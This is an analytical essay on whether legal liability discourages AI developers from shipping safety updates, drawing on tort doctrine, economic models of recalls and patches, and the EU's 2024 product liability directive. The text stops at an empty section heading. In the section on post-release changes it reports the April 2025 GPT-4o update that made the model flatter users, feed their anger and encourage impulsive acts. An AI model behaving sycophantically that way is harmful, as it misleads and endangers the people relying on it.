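# Does liability for changes to deployed AI models discourage safety updates?

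## What a safety update is and how liability can attach to it

AI developers keep changing their models after release by retraining them, rewriting their standing instructions and adjusting the software around them. A safety update is a change of this kind made to reduce harm. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and most of the rules that impose it were developed for goods that a maker sells once and then rarely changes. A developer can often alter a deployed model overnight, so an old worry about product law applies with some force. The worry is that a company that expects a change to cost it money in court may leave the product as it is, even when the change would protect people.

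Suppose a developer learns that in long conversations about self-harm, its public chatbot sometimes gives details it should withhold. Its staff have a fix that removes more than half of these bad answers in tests, but it also makes the chatbot refuse some harmless questions, such as those from novelists or nurses. The developer has to decide whether to release the fix without knowing exactly what it will do across millions of conversations.

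Real developers face this choice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, which the company prepared with more than 170 mental health clinicians. OpenAI estimated that the rate of answers on self-harm that fell short of its own standard dropped by 65%. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI also published scores for the old and new versions across many kinds of disallowed content. Most scores rose. The score for conversations that show an intent to self-harm went from 0.874 to 0.933, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. That drop may be noise, but a side effect of a fix could produce a similar one.

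False alarms are the more predictable drawback. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Consider a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would catch 475 of the 500 with such signs and wrongly flag roughly 10,000 others, so more than 95% of its flags would be mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer people in danger.

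### What can change after release, and who can change it

The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds. Developers change them by further training, which can mean showing the model examples of good answers or using reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. Retraining is the deepest kind of change, and its effects are hard to limit to the intended behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The updated model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. A safety update to the weights runs the same risk of unintended effects, although this update wasn't made for safety.

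A developer can make a safety update without changing a model's weights by editing the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before each conversation begins. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the text that the company uses in its own Claude apps. The April 2026 version includes instructions not to list methods of self-harm, even when helping someone remove dangerous things from the home, and to direct people with eating disorders to a working helpline, because an older one has shut down permanently. Editing the prompt can also be faster than replacing the model. In OpenAI's GPT-4o episode, staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, while restoring the previous model, which they began on Monday, took about 24 hours.

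Filters on the model's inputs and outputs form another layer. Many are classifiers, small models that scan a conversation for one kind of content. Anthropic runs one for suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai, which displays a banner with crisis helplines when the classifier detects such content. The layers can also interact. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can have instructions added to the system prompt partway through. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that put still more of the work outside the main model. A separate model writes short notes on earlier conversations that gave cause for serious concern, and ChatGPT draws on those notes when a later request looks innocent by itself. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to use the notes with care.

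Product settings, the outermost layer, include age limits, break reminders, and rules that send sensitive conversations to a different model. OpenAI's October 2025 update used break reminders and these rules, alongside retraining and wider access to hotlines.

How much of this a developer controls depends on how it released the model. When the developer hosts the model on its own computers, people use it through a website or an API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. The developer can then watch for problems, change any layer and cut off a user. Its business customers also have some control because they can write their own system prompts and often train variants of the model. A fix may therefore reach some users and miss others. For example, Anthropic's changes to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to its API customers.

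A developer that publishes the weights loses most of this control. Anyone can download, run and retrain the model, and the developer can neither see nor correct those copies. It can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two models with published weights, acknowledges that the company could not add protections or revoke access after release. Businesses that run those models may have to build their own versions of the safeguards that OpenAI supplies with its hosted models. In the chatbot example, the fix would then be up to whoever operates each copy.

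### Negligence, strict liability and defect

In the United States, injured people mostly sue under tort law, which judges have developed case by case. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that burden, so the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker took all reasonable care.

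Liability then depends on what counts as a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the classic example of a soft-drink bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. In a design defect, the plan itself is unreasonably dangerous, so every copy shares the problem. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a danger they would not have noticed themselves. The chatbot's trouble with self-harm would usually lead to a claim about design, warnings, or both.

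Even under strict liability, most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which comes close to asking whether the maker behaved reasonably. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the California jury instruction. Once the injured person has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture". It is unclear what counts as the time of manufacture for a chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks.

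American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, and scholars disagree about whether it should be treated as one. Sharkey wants courts to look at defects in the product, because outsiders can rarely see how developers work. Ramakrishnan would prefer that courts look at the developer's conduct. On this view, a system prompt can be treated as part of a design, but the weights are found by trial and error during training, and a human reviewer's lapse is not part of the product. Ramakrishnan has a point about updates, because deciding whether and when to ship a fix is conduct, and it continues long after the first release. In many states, though, an injured person can bring both kinds of claim in one suit, so there is no need to choose between them.

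### Four ways liability bears on an update

Liability can attach most directly when the update itself causes harm. Suppose a retrained chatbot ends a conversation with someone it would previously have calmed down, and that person is hurt. In negligence, the dispute would be over how carefully the developer tested the change, while under strict liability it would be over whether the new version was defective. Either way, the developer faces a new claim because it made the update. Some of this pressure is useful because it gives developers a reason to test before they ship, and a rule that had stopped the April 2025 change to GPT-4o would have benefited users. The pressure becomes a problem when the fix is worthwhile on balance, because the developer may pay damages to the few people it harms and get no credit for the many it protects, who will never know they were at risk.

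An update can also be used as evidence by someone the old version harmed, who may argue that the fix proves the old version was defective, or at least that a safer design was feasible. Roderick Jenks, for example, was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car. The maker, Textron, had put a warning on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back would not see it, and in 2008 it began to put warnings on the back. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire allowed a trial on the claim that Textron should have warned owners after the sale, partly because the new warning suggested that a reasonable seller could have thought one necessary. American evidence law limits this use of later fixes, though with exceptions.

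The investigation behind a fix may hurt a company more in court than the fix itself. To repair the chatbot, staff must first collect its worst conversations, measure how often they occur and write down the results. Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs can use such records as evidence both that the product caused the harm and that the company knew. Evidence that it knew can expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish and are added to compensation. Sharkey expects lawsuits to push companies to keep testing what they have sold, rather than discourage them from looking for problems. Both effects can occur in the same company.

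A change may also alter the product's legal status under change-triggered rules, by which modifying a product brings new duties, a new review or new liability. European Union law, for instance, can treat a product as new after a "substantial modification". Such a rule can make an update burdensome even if the update works perfectly and never comes up at trial. If retraining counts as a large change and editing the system prompt does not, the rule also gives a developer a reason to edit the prompt even where retraining would protect people better.

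All of this makes acting more expensive. Liability for not updating makes inaction expensive. Its best-established American form is a duty to warn after sale, set out in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that does not bind courts but often guides them. As the court quoted it in *Jenks*, the duty depends on four conditions:

- the seller is aware, or ought to be aware, of a substantial danger to people or property from the product;
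- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know of the risk;
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A developer that hosts its chatbot could meet the middle two conditions fairly easily, because it can show a message to everyone who logs in. A developer that has published its weights may not know who is running them. The first condition covers what the seller should have known, so ignorance is not a complete defence. In *Jenks*, the family of a man who died falling from another of Textron's golf cars had written to the company in 2003 to ask for a warning on the back. The company's lawyer asked for details and apparently passed nothing on.

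The duty to do more than warn is weaker. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, argues that American common law imposes no duty to recall a product unless the government has ordered it, and cites the Restatement. Ramakrishnan points to a 2014 decision of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, *Lance v. Wyeth*, which described a drug maker's duty of care as a continuum, running from a warning through a stronger warning to taking the drug off the market. These positions are easier to reconcile for drugs than for chatbots, because recalling pills means retrieving goods already sold, while taking them off the market only stops future sales. The developer of a hosted chatbot supplies it anew in every conversation, so a lawyer could describe an unfixed flaw as careless supply today, without relying on a duty to recall.

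### Liability and prior approval

Liability applies only after someone is hurt, sues and proves a case, and until then the developer can only guess at the cost. Under an approval rule, the maker may not sell or change the product until a public authority agrees. This brings delay and paperwork for good and bad changes alike, whether or not anybody is ever harmed. Sharkey notes that drugs and medical devices in the United States are subject to both liability and approval rules, and would like something similar for AI.

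A device maker that puts off a useful change may fear a lawsuit, or it may not want to wait for the regulator, so the delay alone does not show that liability was the cause. Some makers can avoid that wait through a predetermined change control plan, which a regulator approves in advance, but such a plan would not by itself remove the fear of being sued. The two motives are harder to separate when a rule is triggered by a change, because the same modification can require a new review and affect who pays for later harm.

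### How a developer might respond

The developer with the flawed chatbot has more options than fixing it or doing nothing. Its motive will seldom be visible from outside. Companies leave software alone because customers hate surprises, and withdraw models because they cost too much to run. With that caution, these are the responses to look for:

- It can patch the chatbot and say so, as OpenAI did in October 2025.
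- It can patch quietly. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 change to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had said too little. Nothing in that account points to fear of lawsuits, but a legally motivated silence would look much the same.
- Freezing means leaving the model unchanged although a worthwhile safety update is available. A developer can do this for some users only, for example those on a snapshot, a fixed version that business customers can keep using for a time.
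- The developer can put its effort into a replacement. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in 86%. People still using the older model do not get that improvement until they move.
- Withdrawal can be total, or it can be confined to the people most at risk. An age limit is a partial withdrawal.
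- Finally, a developer can give up the ability to update, by publishing the weights and leaving later fixes to others. Ramakrishnan sees a legal temptation here. A hosted model leaves logs that can connect it to an injury, while someone harmed through a downloaded copy may never be able to prove which model was involved. Under negligence the developer must set that advantage against the risk that a jury will find the release itself careless. Strict liability, Ramakrishnan argues, supplies no such counterweight.

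## Economic models of when a liable firm fixes its product

The developer with the flawed chatbot has to weigh costs that fall at different times and on different people. Economists model such choices by adding up the costs of each option, assuming that the firm can estimate the odds and picks the option that costs it least. Real companies don't always behave this way. The models can show the conditions under which liability would stop a fix, but not how often that happens in practice.

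### The patch decision

Suppose the fix would prevent harm worth *B*, cause new harm worth *N*, and cost *c* to build, test and release. *N* covers people such as the user in distress whom the retrained chatbot turns away. *B* and *N* are expected amounts, meaning the size of each harm multiplied by its probability, and every figure is in millions of dollars. Society gains from the fix if

*B* > *N* + *c*.

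The firm counts only what it expects to pay. Let *a* be the share it pays of the harm it leaves unfixed, and *b* the share it pays of the harm the fix causes. Let *P* be whatever the fix adds to its bill for past injuries, for instance because the news prompts earlier victims to sue. The firm then patches if

*aB* > *bN* + *c* + *P*.

With *B* = 10, *N* = 2 and *c* = 1, society gains 7 from the fix. What the firm does depends on the liability rule:

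| Liability | *a* | *b* | *P* | Saved by patching | Cost of patching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full for both harms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 | Patch |
| Weak for the old flaw, full for the fix | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Freeze |
| Full for both, and the fix stirs up old claims | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 | Freeze |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No legal reason to patch |

In the second row, the firm doesn't patch mostly because of the gap between *a* and *b*. If it paid only a fifth of both harms, patching would save it 2 and cost it 1.4, so it would patch. A gap in the other direction can lead to a harmful patch. A firm that pays for all the harm from the old flaw and none from the fix would release a patch with *N* = 12, which leaves society worse off by 3.

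Insolvency can put a firm in the second row. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a firm cannot pay out more than it has, although for a rich firm this matters only in a large catastrophe. Suppose the flaw carries a 10% chance of a disaster costing 100 million, and the firm is worth 20 million. The expected harm is 10 million, but the firm expects to pay only 2 million, so *a* is 0.2. If the fix's side effects are small, scattered injuries, the firm will pay for those in full.

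Contracts can also lower *a*. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, find that a firm disclaims liability and then spends too little on safety when the customers who have the most accidents also get the largest net benefit from the product. A low *a* can even stop a firm from finding the flaw. In the model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies that deploy AI do too little checking whenever they bear less than the full cost of its failures.

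A firm also considers how a fix will affect its business, so the model needs at least two more terms. Let *G* be the sales and goodwill the firm keeps by fixing the flaw, and *L* the business it loses because the fix irritates people. The firm now patches if *aB* + *G* > *bN* + *c* + *P* + *L*. With *G* = 3 and *L* = 1, it patches in every row of the table, including the one with no liability. If enough novelists and nurses leave to raise *L* to 3, it again doesn't patch in the last three rows. *G* depends partly on the market. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, find that partial liability and concern for reputation can together get firms to invest in safety, but that reputation is worth less to a firm when its rivals' products are similar to its own.

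### Recalls and the floodgates

The third row depends on *P*, and the best-developed account of where *P* comes from is the model of product recalls in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005). Ben-Shahar labelled the paper a very preliminary draft and wrote it just after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004. Tentative studies had linked the drug to heart trouble within a few years of its 1999 launch, and Merck withdrew it after a new study confirmed the risk. Thousands of lawsuits followed.

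In the model, a firm sells a product at a price *V*, which is also what the product is worth to its buyers. At first everybody thinks it safe. Then the firm privately learns that there is a probability *q* that the product is linked to a harm *H*, which is larger than *V*. It can recall the product now or sell it for one more period. For every unit it would sell in that period, it has already sold α units. The harm also has other causes, as heart attacks do, so the product is to blame for only a fraction π of the injuries among its users. Society is better off with a recall if

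*V* < *q*π*H*.

If courts could tell which injuries the product had caused, strict liability would lead the firm to the same decision. The firm would owe the same amount for past injuries whatever it did next, so it would compare only the revenue from further sales with the harm those sales would cause.

The trouble starts when nobody outside the firm can be sure of the cause. While the product stays on sale, only a fraction π of injured users win compensation. But the public and the courts take a recall as a confession. Ben-Shahar assumes that after one, every injured past user sues and wins, including those whose injuries had another cause. This is the "floodgates" effect. The firm now compares

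- *V* − *q*π(1 + α)*H* if it keeps selling, and
- −*q*α*H* if it recalls.

The firm recalls only if *V* < *qH*[π − α(1 − π)]. This test is stricter than the socially optimal one whenever there are past users and some doubt about the cause. In the notation of the patch decision, *B* is *q*π*H*, the cost *c* is the lost revenue *V*, and *P* is α*q*(1 − π)*H*.

If *H* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and π = 0.8, a recall is socially desirable when the product is worth less than 4. If past sales equal one period's sales (α = 1), the firm recalls only when the product is worth less than 3, and if past sales are four times as large, it never recalls. So the longer a product has been on the market, the less willing the firm is to recall it. In 1974 the California Supreme Court assumed the opposite, that growing exposure would give a manufacturer more reason to act.

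Ben-Shahar's evidence that recalls set off large numbers of lawsuits is a handful of drug cases. For example, Bayer faced no lawsuits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before recalling it, although the label already carried a warning, and close to 15,000 within a year afterwards. This is good evidence that a recall can set off lawsuits, but no evidence that Bayer or Merck held back from a recall for fear of them. The model's assumption that every claimant wins is also extreme.

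The same fear makes research less attractive. Suppose a study costing *k* would settle whether the product is harmful, and the firm would keep selling the product without it. The study is worth *q*(π*H* − *V*) to society, but the firm calculates its value using the smaller bracketed term in place of π. In the example with α = 1, a study of a product worth 5 is worth 1.5 to society and 0.5 to the firm. The firm therefore won't pay for a study costing 1, although the study should go ahead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports something similar in cyber insurance, where companies sometimes suppress what they learn about an incident because it could serve as evidence of negligence.

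Ben-Shahar concludes that heavier liability would make all this worse. His formula supports the narrower claim that a firm is less willing to announce a recall the more past users can collect because of it. But if courts raised every award by the same percentage, with or without a recall, a firm that would recall some products would recall more of them. In the example with α = 1, raising awards by one third moves the firm's cut-off from 3 to 4, the socially optimal level. With α = 4, no increase helps, because the extra claims from past users cancel the firm's future savings.

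His remedies all aim to make the bill for past injuries independent of the recall:

- Courts could cut awards after a recall to the fraction π. They would have to know π, though the jump in lawsuits might give them a rough idea.
- American courts could rely on the evidence rule that bars later safety measures as proof of fault. If the rule stopped all the extra claims, *P* would be zero. If a recall still alerted some people who then won, *P* would shrink without vanishing.
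- Where a federal agency had approved the product, the law could block claims over units sold before the firm learned of the risk. Courts would then have to establish when it learned.

Ben-Shahar is wary of punitive damages for delay. A court that misjudges what the firm knew, and when, could push it into rash recalls or discourage it from recalling products. He admits that the remedies he prefers also have a drawback, because they reduce the harm the product causes but reduce victims' compensation by more.

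### When nobody need notice the fix

Ben-Shahar's result is weaker for hosted chatbots. Unlike a drug company recalling a pill, the developer of a hosted chatbot can often fix it without the public knowing, and it keeps its revenue while doing so.

The firm in his model gives up revenue *V* when it acts, so even a small *P* can deter it from acting. But a firm would release a patch that costs almost nothing unless *P* exceeded all the future harm the patch would prevent. In the recall example, past use would have to be more than four times future use for that to happen. A chatbot that millions of people had used for years before anyone found the flaw might meet that condition, but one that its developer replaces every few months probably would not. If the fix means shutting down an old model that customers still pay for, lost revenue again becomes a reason not to act.

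A firm can also fix its product without announcing it. If past victims have only some chance of hearing about a quiet fix, the firm should multiply *P* by that chance. In the third row of the table, where *P* is 8, the firm patches as long as the chance is below 87.5%. But a plaintiff's lawyer may later find the fix in the company's files and present the silence as a cover-up. If that would raise *P* from 8 to 20, the firm patches quietly only when the chance is below 35%.

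Ben-Shahar's reasoning therefore implies that a developer that hosts its own model is more likely to fix it quietly than to leave it unchanged. A quiet fix still protects future users, but past victims may never learn that the chatbot contributed to their injuries, and other developers don't hear about a flaw their own models may share. A law that made developers announce every safety fix would address these problems, but it would also make past victims almost certain to find out about the fix. Unless the law also stopped them from using the fix as evidence in court, some firms that would have patched quietly might not patch at all. Developers that publish their model's weights can hardly fix it quietly, because people have to hear about a new version before they can download it.

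### Buying back and warning

*Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) uses two recalls to introduce a model of products already in people's homes. In 2000, two customers told the American retailer Williams-Sonoma that they could not turn off the gas on a small grill. The company contacted the nearly 1,000 buyers and offered them the $200 price plus a $50 gift certificate, and all but two of the grills came back. The heater maker BernzOMatic had much less success with a recall it began in 1987, after almost forty people had died. It offered $250 for heaters that had sold for $35, but by one estimate more than 7,000 of the 40,000 sold stayed in use.

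Under strict liability, owners in this model have no reason to stop using a dangerous product unless the firm pays them to, because it will fully compensate them for any injury. Suppose, for illustration, that the product's value to owners is evenly distributed between $20 and $120, and the firm discovers an expected harm of $80 per unit. Everyone who values it below $80 should give it up. However, the firm minimizes its total costs by offering only $50, because raising the offer also means paying more to people who would have accepted less. At that price, 30% of owners return the product, and another 30% keep using it even though its expected harm exceeds its value to them.

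The firm also makes too few offers, because it ignores the gain to the many owners who receive more than the product was worth to them. The $50 buyback saves the firm an average of $9 per customer, but society gains $13.50 when the owners' gain is included. If tracing and contacting people costs $12 per customer, the firm makes no offer, even though society would benefit from one. Strict liability is still better than no liability, under which the firm would never contact anyone.

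Spier then replaces strict liability with a form of negligence, under which the firm pays for injuries only if it failed to issue a warning that was worth its cost. Warned owners bear their own losses, so those who value the product below $80 stop using it. Society gains $18 from this, before subtracting the $12 cost of contacting people. The firm sends the warning because it would otherwise face $80 of liability per customer. In this model the rule gives the best outcome for society as a whole, though the warned owners who stop using the product get no refund.

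To apply the rule, a court would have to know how much owners value the product, what a warning costs and what the firm had learned. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions". The rule also gives the firm the least reason to design a safe product, since later warnings partly substitute for good design. This does no harm if buyers can judge the design before they buy, but if they cannot, strict liability may work better at the design stage.

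Ben-Shahar finds much the same distortion under negligence as under strict liability. Spier does not, because nobody in Spier's model has a past claim that the warning would revive, so *P* is zero. *P* was also close to zero for Williams-Sonoma, whose grills had injured no one. This difference also explains why Spier thinks that multiplying damages could encourage recalls when victims struggle to prove what caused their injuries, while Ben-Shahar expects a multiplier to discourage recalls.

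Neither model includes repair, and a safety update is usually a repair. A hosted chatbot's users have nothing to send back, so the problem of the low offer does not arise. A similar duty to fix flaws might still help. Suppose a firm that makes a careful, worthwhile fix owes nothing for its side effects, and a firm that fails to make such a fix pays in full. In the third row of the table, patching would then cost 9 and save 10, so the firm would patch. It would freeze again if *P* rose above 9, because the duty does not affect claims from the past.

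Liability can also change how much a firm invests in safety before release. In Chen and Hua's *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability* (2010), more liability makes a firm more willing to fix or recall a bad product, as in Spier and unlike in Ben-Shahar. But a firm that expects to fix problems later has less reason to prevent them before sale. However, buyers who expect compensation buy more, which makes early investment more profitable. As liability rises, investment before sale can therefore first grow and then shrink. Chen and Hua find that full liability is generally best for society when a bad product could do great harm, and that partial liability is sometimes better when the potential harm is smaller. For AI, the worry would be that a developer tests less before release because it can patch the model later.

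### Patches that customers have to install

Much like an ordinary software company, a developer that publishes its weights or lets business customers stay on a snapshot can write a fix, but somebody else has to install it. Economists have modelled this situation for security patches.

*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu and colleagues, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release patches and a business customer that decides when to install them. Total losses are lowest when their schedules match, but the schedules can diverge because each side considers its own costs. An agreement to share the customer's patching costs can align the schedules. Making the vendor liable for damage cannot align schedules that don't already match. This is plausible because compensation after an attack does not reduce the cost of installing a patch.

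August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, add that users endanger one another, because each unpatched machine helps an attack to spread. They compare making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay for users' patching costs, and setting a government security standard. Much depends on how common "zero-day" attacks are, meaning attacks that come before the vendor has released a patch. When the vendor has time to invest in better security, they find:

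| Policy | Zero-day attacks rare | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise security investment and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part helps if patching is cheap; ineffective if it is expensive |
| Government standard | Can beat both kinds of liability | Paying part of patching costs works better, unless patching is expensive |

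In the short run, with the software's quality fixed, making a vendor liable for losses doesn't improve welfare. August, in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that a liable vendor tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the product. Even where it also spends more on security, the loss of users usually outweighs the benefit. Having the vendor pay for patching works differently because it changes what users do. August suggests that vendors could give a discount to customers who keep their software patched, and an AI developer could offer the same to businesses that promptly move off an old model snapshot.

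Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, is similarly lukewarm about liability, finding that imposing it on a software monopolist guarantees neither better security nor a gain for society. The outcome depends on what customers will pay, how well they understand security and how much protection each dollar of security work buys. In a companion model, the monopolist never voluntarily shares its customers' risk, but a government can get it to improve the product by requiring some sharing. Subsidizing customers' own spending on security makes the monopolist's product worse. Kim's results concern quality at the time of sale, so they apply only indirectly to later patches.

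These models fit a hosted chatbot less well. Its developer both writes and installs the fix, so there is no scheduling problem. One person's outdated copy also doesn't usually infect anyone else's, though an insecure AI agent with access to other systems could come closer to doing so.

### Liability for AI developers

Most recent work on AI is about how liability affects safety before release. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system to decide whether to take an action that may injure a patient. The system sometimes hallucinates, which makes its advice no better than a coin toss. The doctor can check the advice, but this takes effort and catches only some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but customers cannot see whether it has.

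If only the doctor is liable, the doctor checks as much as is best for society, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because it cannot charge for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, though still too little. Doctors then often check too little because they can pass on the blame, but those who fear for their reputations may check too much or avoid AI they should use. De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the professional liable is better only where checking is critical. As the technology improves, checking matters less and the case for making the developer liable becomes stronger.

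The model ends at the sale, but its logic also applies to later fixes that customers do not notice. These fixes bring in no goodwill, so *G* is zero and liability may be the only financial reason to make them. In the model, however, better baseline technology can lead professionals to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile, and a safety update that users do notice might have the same effect.

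Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that an AI provider has a motive to invest in safety even when it isn't liable for accidents. The provider sells access to its model to competing companies, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots, and these companies bear the cost of accidents. They will pay more for a safer model, so the provider invests in safety to charge more. It may still invest too little, because it bargains with each company separately and gets only part of the value it creates. Competition drives the companies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. Making the provider liable leads to similar results.

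Two of Tsoy's assumptions matter a great deal for updates. Tsoy assumes that safety work never makes the model less useful, which rules out the refused novelist and the worst of *N*. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks. The order of events matters too, because Tsoy's provider invests before negotiating its fee, whereas a provider that makes a fix mid-contract cannot raise its fee until the contract is up for renewal.

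*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a single maker of self-driving cars whose safety builds up over time, using figures from the US car market. In the model, strict liability for part of the harm makes the cars safer in the long run but reduces spending on safety in the early years. An earlier version with the same title attributes part of this early reduction to lower sales, because liability postpones the launch and slows the spread of the cars, and a maker with fewer customers has less reason to invest. Negligence liability encourages early investment without reducing safety later on. The model assumes a monopolist, and a developer racing several rivals might be less willing to delay its launch.

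Langlais and Li, in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, come closer to modeling updates by including maintenance. The designer of a robot is liable for accidents while the robot runs by itself, and spends money on upkeep to reduce the harm. Liability shifts to the user when they take the controls. In a later version (2025), they find that the best mix of rules depends on market size, but that using strict liability extensively is never the best choice.

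A liable firm can also make its product do less. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study products, such as self-driving cars, whose makers choose how much to leave to the machine. They find that charging the maker more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society even if it reduces research, because it stops the maker from giving the machine too much autonomy. If a disaster would be too large for any firm to pay for, liability cannot bring about the right amount of research into preventing it. In a later version of the paper, Chen and Hua find that direct regulation of the risk can do better. The developer of the flawed chatbot could similarly add an age limit or block a topic, which may be cheaper than a fix and easier to defend in court.

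## What European liability law says about updates

A firm deciding whether to patch a model holds back when it expects to pay for most of the harm a fix causes and little of the harm it leaves unfixed. Those shares depend on the law. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. It replaces a 1985 directive and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. No court has ruled on it yet, so this section relies on its wording alone.

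The directive's articles are the rules that member states must write into national law. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain those rules and guide judges but are not binding by themselves. Several of the hard questions about updates arise because a recital and an article do not quite match.

Software is a product under the directive, even if people only use it over the internet, and recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts must relax this burden in some cases, for example when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

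Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, though other laws may. The developer of the chatbot with the self-harm flaw might therefore owe a great deal after a suicide attempt, but nothing under this directive to a novelist whose question the chatbot refuses to answer. This encourages patching, because much of the everyday harm from an overcautious fix never reaches a court. But if the flaw is bad investment advice, the directive gives the developer no reason to fix it, because the loss is purely financial.

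### Control lasts as long as the ability to update

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer's responsibility depended mainly on the state of the product when the manufacturer put it into circulation. The 2024 directive extends that responsibility for as long as the product stays within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control when it supplies or modifies part of the product, or authorises someone else to do so. It also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through a third party, even if it never uses that ability. On this wording, the developer of a hosted chatbot stays in control until it shuts the chatbot down, and probably cannot end its control by announcing that support has ended.

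A maker's control over a product affects how a court decides whether it was defective. Under Article 7(2)(e), the court considers when the product went on the market or, if the maker kept control after that, when the product left that control. People may expect more of a chatbot in 2030 than they did in 2027, so a developer that keeps control of its chatbot but changes nothing for those three years can fall behind the standard. However, timing is only one of the circumstances a court considers, and under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better one exists.

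Control also limits the later-defect defence. Under Article 11(1)(c), a maker owes nothing if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Under Article 11(2), it loses this defence if the defect is due to any of the following and the cause lies within its control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system;
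- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety";
- a substantial modification.

A developer that ships a faulty safety update or fails to ship a necessary one therefore cannot argue that the fault arose after the sale. This raises the firm's share of the harm from both the old flaw (*a*) and the fix (*b*). A firm that pays in full for both will make a worthwhile fix unless doing so prompts claims for past harm.

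Recital 51 states that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates, which is consistent with Article 11(2). Nobody can use the directive to force a developer to write a patch, but a developer that does not write one may have to pay for resulting injuries. The recital discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, whereas the article covers any update needed for safety. A developer might argue that the recital narrows the article, so that the developer would lose the defence for neglecting a security hole but not for neglecting bad answers about self-harm. That argument looks weak because Article 11(2) separately covers defects due to software, which include bad answers from a chatbot.

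Makers may also be able to use the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), which applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Article 11(2) does not take this defence away from software makers, because its exception covers only "paragraph 1, point (c)", the later-defect defence. Member states can restrict the development-risk defence under Article 18, which lets them keep existing restrictions or add new ones for specific categories of products. Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, wrongly lists software, missing updates and substantial modifications as cases in which a company cannot rely on the defence. This mistake could itself discourage updates, because a company that believed it would expect every update to make it liable for faults that nobody could have found.

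The defence will rarely excuse a developer that ignores a fault it knows about. Courts must ask what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, not what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by not looking for faults. It is less clear which date courts should use when they assess that knowledge. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the maker's control. A developer would prefer the earlier date. It would excuse a fault in a chatbot released in 2027 if researchers first learned how to detect that fault in 2028. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that later knowledge counts against a developer that could still have acted on it. No court has chosen between these readings. If courts chose the earlier date, developers would benefit from freezing a model with the kind of fault that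 safety research tends to uncover after release.

### Using the fix as evidence

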